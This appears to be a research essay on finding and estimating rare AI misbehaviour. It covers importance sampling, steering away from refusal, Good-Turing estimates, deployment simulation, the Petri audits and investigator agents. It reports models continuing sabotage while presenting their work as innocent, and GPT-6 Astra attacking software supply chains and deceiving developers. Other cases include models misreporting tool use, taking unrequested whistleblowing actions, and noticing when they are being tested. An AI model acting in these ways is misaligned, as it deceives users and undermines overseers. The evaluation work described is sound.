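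Estimating how often an agent will take a rare action also requires many runs. When the behaviour is one exact sentence, a tester can read its probability directly from the model's calculations. But an agent can take a password in more ways than a tester could list, so the tester has to run the whole session repeatedly. Measuring a probability of 0.0001 with modest precision takes about 100,000 runs, so testing 1,000 sessions would take about 100 million.

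### Making the rare behaviour common

Statisticians have long used *importance sampling* to estimate the rate of a rare event with fewer samples. They sample from a different distribution in which the event is common, and give each occurrence less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of a case x and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x) of an event. The average over all the samples is an unbiased estimate of the real rate, provided that q gives some probability to every case in which the event could really occur.

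Wu and Hilton tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using very small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs from fixed recipes, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often the model would output a particular word fragment next. They picked fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

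Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, with calculations inside the model used to identify which inputs made the rare output more likely. Both did better than the alternatives. But they work only if the search finds some inputs that produce the output, and Wu and Hilton wanted a method that would work even when such inputs are too hard to find.

They instead studied the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it. One version splits this activity into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them in every possible pair. In the office example, suppose the finance system rejects the agent's account in one session out of 1,000 and a password is within reach in one out of 1,000. A tester with 10,000 sessions would probably never see both at once, but could calculate that they should occur together once in a million sessions if they are independent.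 That estimate would be far too low if the office tends to leave passwords in shared folders because its accounts often fail.

This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to other outputs whose true probabilities they knew. Testers of a real system wouldn't know those probabilities, so they should expect larger errors. The outputs were also single word fragments, which seldom worry an overseer and which a simple filter could block.

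In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They kept the request fixed and changed the model that answered it. To do this, they took the difference between the model's average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, which gave them a pattern associated with refusing. Partly removing this pattern while the model writes, a technique called *steering*, makes the model refuse less often.

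Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries. With 500 samples, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. If a steered model gives harmful answers half the time, 500 samples from it will contain about 250. If each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model than under the steered one, it counts as 1/5,000 of an event, and the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 0.0001.

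Heavier steering produces more harmful answers, but makes them less like what the original model would write. The weights then vary widely, and a single sample can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the steered model close to the original, for example by using it only for the first few words of an answer and letting the original model finish. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

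They tested the method on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain somebody's bank details, without using any tricks to get round the model's refusals. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request from each of five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

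Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its errors matter more with so many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Some of the rise could therefore be due to the judge's errors, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them.

The estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most requests. Angell and colleagues say that steering requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. The method helped most with flattery, which was rarer, and made less difference when the behaviour was common enough to count directly.

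The comparison can't show how accurate the smallest estimates are. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. When ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, and the researchers left those requests out of the comparison. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to check by counting.

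Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the original model sometimes does harm in a way that the steered model almost never does, most sets of samples will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. For example, an agent that takes a password to finish a job might not be suppressing a refusal, so removing the pattern for refusal could leave the theft as rare as before.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who ask for the same thing in other words.

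A tester can combine risk estimates for many inputs to predict the risk from new ones. If a fraction F of inputs has a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one input in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 new inputs will. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of their rewritten requests and used it to predict the risk for the other 70% well. But they split the rewritten versions at random, so almost every original request must have had versions in both groups. The result therefore shows that the prediction works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not how well it works for new subjects.

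The method requires access to the model's parameters, which an office buying an agent from a supplier won't have. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to conversations by multiplying the sample weights from successive turns. If the original and steered models' probabilities differ by a factor of two on each of 20 turns, the final weight can differ by a factor of a million, so the estimate may need far more samples. The method could therefore save far fewer samples for an agent that works for hours than for a chatbot.

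### Kinds of action that nobody has seen

All these methods for estimating elicitation probabilities require the tester to specify the behaviour in advance, because a person or program has to decide whether each answer counts as an example of it. Testers can't specify an action they didn't anticipate. But if they read the logs without a fixed checklist, they can still estimate the chance that the next run will contain a kind of action that hasn't appeared before.

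Suppose the overseers read 2,000 randomly chosen runs and sort every improper action they find into kinds, five of which occur exactly once. The probability that the next run will show a new kind is then about 5/2,000, or 0.25%. In general, the estimate is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of runs. Statisticians call this the *Good-Turing estimate*, after Alan Turing, who devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

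To see why it works, suppose someone has read all but one of the 2,000 runs. The remaining run would surprise them only if it contained a kind of action found in none of the others. If no run contains more than one kind, this is true of exactly five of the 2,000 runs. The chance that the next run surprises the overseers should therefore be about five in 2,000, provided that all the runs come independently from the same distribution.

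The count of five could easily have been two or ten by chance, so a rough 95% range for the estimate is 0.1% to 0.6%. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, but this doesn't mean the true rate is zero. For example, if the overseers have found no improper actions of any kind in 2,000 runs, the combined rate could still be 0.15% by the rule of three.

The estimate applies to the next run, and multiplying it by 10 million uses would be a mistake, because each new kind stops being new once somebody has seen it. In 1956, Good and George Toulmin worked out how many new kinds to expect in a larger sample. If N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, N₃ the number seen three times, and so on, then t times as many additional runs should reveal about

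N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

new kinds. Suppose five kinds of improper action occurred once, two occurred twice and one occurred three times. Another 2,000 runs should then reveal about 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 new kinds. But for another 20,000 runs, t is 10 and the formula gives 50 − 200 + 1,000 = 850, which is useless. The plain formula breaks down soon after the sample has doubled, so it can't take an overseer from a few thousand test runs to millions of uses.

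The estimate also depends on how people sort the actions. If they count "used the manager's password" and "used the director's password" as different kinds, more kinds will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise. They should decide how finely to divide the actions before counting. They also need a random sample of runs rather than a list of published incidents, because companies tend to leave out cases that resemble earlier ones, which makes new kinds look more common than they are.

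Software testers use the same reasoning. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treated automated testing as a search for species, where a species might be a new path through a program's code. Testers can then use the number of paths seen only once to estimate how likely the next random input is to find a new one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used a Good-Turing argument to show that, for certain arbitrary facts, a model whose probabilities match its training text must invent facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

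Neither of these uses concerns improper actions by agents, but an overseer could apply the calculation to agent logs with almost no extra work. It would help the overseer decide whether to read another 1,000 logs. It wouldn't identify the unseen actions or measure how much harm they would do. Two offices could both have an estimate of 0.25% even if the next new action would be giving a file an odd name in one office and emptying a bank account in the other.

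## Replaying and simulating deployment before release

All these estimates need a random sample of the situations in which a system will work. Before a release there is no such sample, because nobody has used the new system yet. But a developer with an earlier product has records of what people asked it, and can put the new system in the same situations. OpenAI announced a method for this, *Deployment Simulation*, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full study is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

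1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count. The share of simulated replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
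5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and report how far off the forecasts were.

In the office, the supplier would give the new agent the requests that the old agent received last month. If the finance system rejected the old agent's account in one of those sessions, the new agent would also face a rejected account, even though no tester had thought to test for that.

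### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They also excluded business customers, programming tools and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

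They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as harassment or praise for extremists. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For nine of the categories, OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which a model had misbehaved. Across three model changes, this gives 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they couldn't show a change. Over all 27 cases the gap is smaller, with Deployment Simulation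 correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

However, the method did not beat a forecast that takes no work, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted in a public registration that it would. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

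The chosen score gives most weight to common behaviours, and a few categories decided the result. GPT-5.2 had misstated what its tools did in 65 replies per 100,000. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, so it gave an impressive warning of a threefold rise. But it also forecast that replies with invented facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, and they rose to 322. Compared with simply using the old rates as forecasts, the simulation's gain in the first category and its loss in the second nearly cancelled out. A large error in a third category, discussed below, accounted for most of the remaining loss.

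Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 in each of these categories. Nobody can know before a release which categories will change that much. In the nine that changed less, the simulation did better in three. The better argument for simulation is that a forecast that repeats the old rates can never predict a change, however good its average score.

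Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. The simulation's rate forecasts still beat those from the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

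### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something, so the user thinks it looked up the answer. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it beforehand.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step three. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations, their audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. They are careful about how much this proves, since it is only one behaviour and a fairly common one. They also knew about the behaviour before they ran the audit.

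The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If a model misbehaves at a different rate when its own conversations are replayed, the simulated environment must differ from the real one. The remaining error comes from how conversations changed between one model's release and the next. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can also offset each other, so some of the good forecasts may have been lucky.

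Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this. Unrealistic tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file read may not return what it did last month.

The researchers had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in 0.003% or more of its real replies. An audit of about 700,000 conversations after the release found none. By the rule of three, this result could rule out rates above roughly 0.0004%, but only if the audit never missed a case. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance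 that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is about 5%.

The prediction held if an assumption about the audit is correct, but calculator hacking is almost the only evidence for that assumption. The check was also done on real conversations. GPT-5.4 apparently introduced no new behaviour of that frequency, so its release couldn't show whether the simulation would have caught one.

### A language model in place of the tools

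Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems would avoid this problem, but it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent under test issues a command, the second model writes what the computer would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave the second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services.

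In a test of realism, another model saw the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and had to say which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no extra help, and in 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%. However, both the simulator and the judge were GPT-5.4, so if the simulator introduced a flaw that GPT-5.4 can't detect, the judge would miss it too. The agent under test will often be a newer and stronger model, which might notice the flaw.

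A more basic difficulty in looking for unanticipated actions is that the simulation is likely to be least accurate when the new agent does something the old one never did, because the record of the original session is then less useful. Suppose the old office agent reported the rejected account and stopped. The record then contains nothing about the shared folder, so if the new agent opens it, the simulator has to make up the contents and might well include no passwords. A saved copy of the real folder would prevent this, as the saved code did for Codex, but the supplier can't easily save a copy of somebody else's finance system.

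### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs once in ten million replies, a simulation of one million replies will miss it about 90% of the time. More computing power helps, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the methods for rare outputs described earlier.

Neither remedy works for a new affordance. If the old office agent had no access to the finance system, nobody asked it to file a claim there, and its records contain no rejected accounts. A larger sample would have none either, so there are no cases to reweight. The supplier may give the new agent access to the finance system because it is more capable, and people who trust it more will give it longer and more delicate jobs. Carlsmith worries about a first real opportunity to do serious harm, which would be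 missing from the old records for the same reason.

Williams and colleagues accept this. Their good results come from a series of similar chat products, and they warn against treating those results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

In ordinary chat, old conversations still have some value for forecasting how a new model will behave. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much weaker models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better. The usefulness of public data matters mostly to outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's records. However, rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to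 week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

The replay also covers only one reply per conversation, so it has the same weakness as testing Centaur one choice at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for chatbots, not agents that change files as they work.

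### Building the situation on purpose

Overseers who can't wait for a situation to appear in the records can create it themselves. They write a scenario in which a harmful action is available and perhaps tempting, and make sure the action has no real effects if the agent takes it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on 297 scenarios of this kind. In each one, a model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had a whole task to do alone, such as adjusting how a future model would behave. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the result would threaten the model's own continued operation. AISI tested four of Anthropic's Claude models. Automated graders read the transcripts, and people reviewed the cases they flagged. None of the models sabotaged anything of its own accord.

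AISI wrote the scenarios instead of sampling them from real research tasks, so the result can't be turned into a rate for real work.

In a less natural test, AISI had another model produce sessions in which an agent was already sabotaging the research, cut them off at various points, and let the Claude models continue. This time the models differed. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier history included reasoning about it, in 65% of cases its own reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as innocent. The figure was between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

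Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had looked the same in the first test, and differed only when given a history that neither would have produced alone. AISI concedes that agents may never encounter such a history in practice, though an agent could inherit another's unfinished work when several models share a project. AISI also doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

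### Replaying an incident in simulation

AISI based its second simulation on the July incident, in which agents in its own tests acted against real people and organisations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), published in September, describes how the institute recreated similar conditions with no connection to the outside world. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people install. An "auditor" model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the agent's surroundings. If the auditor made a mistake that revealed the simulation, it could roll the session back and use extra turns to try again.

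Some of the simulations included *compaction messages*. When a session becomes too long for a model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model works from the summary. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident, but AISI also wrote scenarios without them. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which it thinks would probably have blocked much of what followed.

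GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

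Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An overseer who recorded only whether the agent had asked before acting would have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three.

Like the rates from Anthropic's replays, the 29.2% applies to one kind of situation, not to ordinary use. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a deployment simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who ran only this replay would have seen an improvement, but Astra did nearly five times as badly as Sol in the constructed scenario. The two tests counted different misdeeds,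 but even if they had counted the same ones, the results could both be true, because a new model can behave better in the situations people usually create and worse in a rare one.

AISI knew to build this scenario because the July incident had already happened. In June, its staff might have had no reason to write it. The institute concluded that spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question", as quoted by Help Net Security.

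### Whether the system can tell

A constructed scenario is informative only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model acts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

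Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished session and asked whether the session came from a test or real use. They searched GPT-5.2's reasoning during the session for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. They also searched for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want.

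| Sessions | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The tests for scheming look for models that covertly work against their overseers. The 26.80% figure is an average over 15 quite different scenarios, and almost all of the mentions of a test came from one scenario, where the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 never mentioned a test in eight of the others, but the separate copy recognised nearly every one of those sessions as a test when asked. A tester who searches the reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing therefore learns little about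 whether the model could tell it was being tested.

Conversely, a model that can correctly say whether a conversation is a test when asked may not have been thinking about that during the conversation. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its mistakes about real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, both of which resemble tests.

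Replayed conversations look far more like real use than the constructed tests do. I am still cautious about the near-identical figures of 5.38% and 5.12%, because the detector's task was to separate tests from real use, not replays from originals. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model, and it might notice that it wouldn't have written them.

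Other developers have begun to make the same comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a set of jailbreak tests, in which Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers think this may be a good habit.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which asks models to tell 413 test sessions from 333 real ones, chooses the wording separately for each model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* asks no questions and looks instead for a difference in the models' internal activity between test and real prompts. In all six models studied, a simple measurement at the best layer scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50%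 for guessing.

### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell AISI's scenarios from real use and whether they mention this without being asked. The clues can come from the task or from the surroundings. As an example of clues from the surroundings, when AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform, the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a staff member, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

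Improving the test software removed most clues of this kind. In tests published in November 2025, AISI ran ordinary tasks from real use inside its improved software, and models could no longer reliably tell them from the originals. When asked, the models could still pick out the alignment tests, because the tasks themselves were suspicious. The same was true of all four models in the sabotage tests of April 2026.

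This is hard to fix because the tester wants to study the same feature that makes the scenario suspicious. An expense claim with a rejected account, a deadline and a password within reach looks like a test because those things rarely occur together. Removing the password makes the scenario more believable, but then it no longer tests whether the system would use the password. Replays avoid the problem by using situations that actually occurred, but few of those include a password within reach.

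A model's awareness that it is in a simulation could distort the results in either direction. The usual fear is that a model behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching, but a model that believes nothing is real may also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it argued that its targets were simulated. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that some models act misaligned because they have inferred that the researcher is looking for misalignment. If so, Astra might have carried out some of its attacks because it inferred that AISI was looking for them. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results.

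Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't make it certain of that. In the sycophancy experiments, models whose instructions described a live deployment still put the probability of being in a test at between 15% and 55%. Their estimates were as high or higher with no instructions about the setting.

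## Searching for actions nobody has listed

Replays and reconstructed incidents start from situations that somebody has already encountered. To find an action before it causes an incident, a test has to put the system in situations that the test's designer didn't work out in advance, and someone has to notice when the system does something remarkable. Neither is much use alone, because a tester whose form has no entry for the action can miss it even when it occurs, and careful reading can't reveal it if the situation that leads to it never arises.

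### A model that plays the user and the tools

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free program that hands much of this work to language models. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and what to explore in it. One model, the auditor, turns this into a full scenario by writing the target model's instructions, playing the user and making up the output of every tool. It reads each reply before deciding what to do next, so it can follow up an odd remark. If an approach leads nowhere, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the finished transcripts so people can read the most interesting ones.

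In the office example, a seed might describe the finance system rejecting the agent's account an hour before a deadline. The auditor would write the error message and, if the agent then opened the shared folder, invent the folder's contents. An ordinary scripted test fails at this point because it has no response prepared for an action nobody expected.

Anthropic released Petri with 111 seeds, one of which tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows. The company tested them on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. The tested models sometimes deceived users, undermined oversight, helped with misuse, or reported apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers without being asked. After reading transcripts of these reports, the researchers changed one circumstance at a time. Models reported more often when they were working autonomously and when the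 company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing.

The models may have been acting out a story in which somebody ought to blow the whistle. To test this, Anthropic wrote scenarios in which the company did something harmless, such as secretly dumping clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often. An overseer who had listed "fails to report a crime" and "reports a crime too hastily" could easily have left out "reports a company for something harmless".

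Petri still needs people to supply the ideas, because Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variants of a seed. The auditor can also spoil a test by leading the target. In early whistleblowing tests, it sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so those runs showed whether the target would take a hint rather than what it would do unasked.

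Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The filter and more realistic versions of the old seeds together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But several models also scored lower on *unprompted initiative*, meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody requested. The opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and the transcripts suggest that some models missed them. A lower score may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

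According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each on its own. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with that product's own instructions and tools. This makes the test more realistic, but the auditor has less freedom to invent situations because it no longer controls the instructions or tools.

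The added realism may not change the result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. Their score for how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly.

Petri's auditor improvises, which also makes it poorly suited to measurement. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor makes up the surroundings differently each time, so two runs of the same scenario aren't really repeats. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool, now integrated with Petri, for measuring a behaviour that researchers can already name. One model studies a description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios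 that might produce it, a third plays them out, and a judge scores the results. A typical user would discover a behaviour with Petri and then use Bloom to find out how common it is.

### Rewarding the search for being different

A search optimised only for success tends to find the same thing repeatedly. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, where they trained models to find prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way.

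The researchers first gave the target many prompts, recorded its answers, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. Then they had the investigator propose prompts for new answers and trained it to favour the prompts that best produced those answers. Some investigators learned little more than to ask the target to repeat the desired words.

To get other strategies, they penalised prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have proposed. The reward for a prompt x that aims at an answer y became

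log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p is the probability that the target gives the answer, q is the probability that earlier investigators would have proposed the prompt, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 earns about 0.24, using natural logarithms. A new prompt with p = 0.3 and q = 0.001 earns about 2.25, so the investigator learns to prefer it despite its lower success rate. Later rounds found subtler methods, such as starting a famous quotation that the target would finish with the desired words.

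The trained investigators got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests, and got models to state falsehoods in 85% of attempts. But somebody still has to specify the behaviour to look for. In the office example, this method could find unexpected situations in which the agent uses another person's password, provided somebody had already thought of that behaviour.

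Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, leave the choice of tasks to the machine. One model, the scientist, tests another, the subject, in a loop:

1. Keep an archive of the tasks found so far, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Show the scientist a random selection.
2. Have the scientist write a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks its work and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves the tasks.
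3. Find the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the proposal unless it judges it "interestingly new" compared with them.
4. Have the subject try the tasks several times. Record those it consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failures, add them to the archive, and return to step 1.

GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, and these fell into 25 groups. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row but solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues.

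When the search ended, about 20% of proposals still counted as new, so it had not exhausted the possible tasks. This figure resembles a Good-Turing estimate but can't be used as one, because the scientist chose each task after seeing earlier ones rather than sampling at random from what users will ask for.

For an overseer, the main weakness is that the loop rewards new tasks rather than new actions. All 1,330 tasks could produce the same kind of behaviour, and the score records only whether the subject succeeded. If an agent filed a claim using the manager's password, the archive would show only that it can file claims. The overseer could keep the loop but archive the agent's side effects instead, saving any run whose effects differ from those of all earlier runs. Software testers do something similar when they keep any input that reaches a new path through a program.

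### Forbidden lists and authorised lists

Petri's judge scores each transcript on 36 qualities. Most are specific, such as deceiving the user, but "misaligned behavior" is a deliberate catch-all for anything that might be concerning. The judge can use it to flag an action nobody listed, but only if it classifies that action as concerning.

A record of what the agent changed depends less on such judgement. Overseers can compare this record with a list of forbidden actions and flag any match, or with a list of authorised actions and flag everything else. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended the second approach for controlling access to computers. If someone forgets to list a permission, a legitimate user gets refused and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets the wrong person in and perhaps nobody notices.

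Suppose the office asks its agent to update the mileage rate in 12 expense templates. Software on the computer records every file the agent creates, changes or deletes. The forbidden list covers deleting files, changing permissions and installing programs. The authorised list contains only changes to the 12 templates.

The agent updates the templates and then notices that a nightly program will restore the old versions. It edits the computer's schedule to turn that program off, but the same program also backs up everybody's claims.

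| Recorded effect | Forbidden list | Authorised list |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 12 templates | No flag | No flag |
| Created automatic backup copies of the templates | No flag | Flag |
| Updated the spreadsheet program's temporary files | No flag | Flag |
| Changed the schedule for the nightly program | No flag | Flag |

Nobody had thought to forbid changing the schedule, so only the authorised list catches it. That list also raises two false alarms. Suppose these occur in every run, and the agent changes the schedule in one run out of 200. In 1,000 runs, the authorised list produces 2,000 false alarms and five real ones. At a minute each, reading them all takes over 33 hours.

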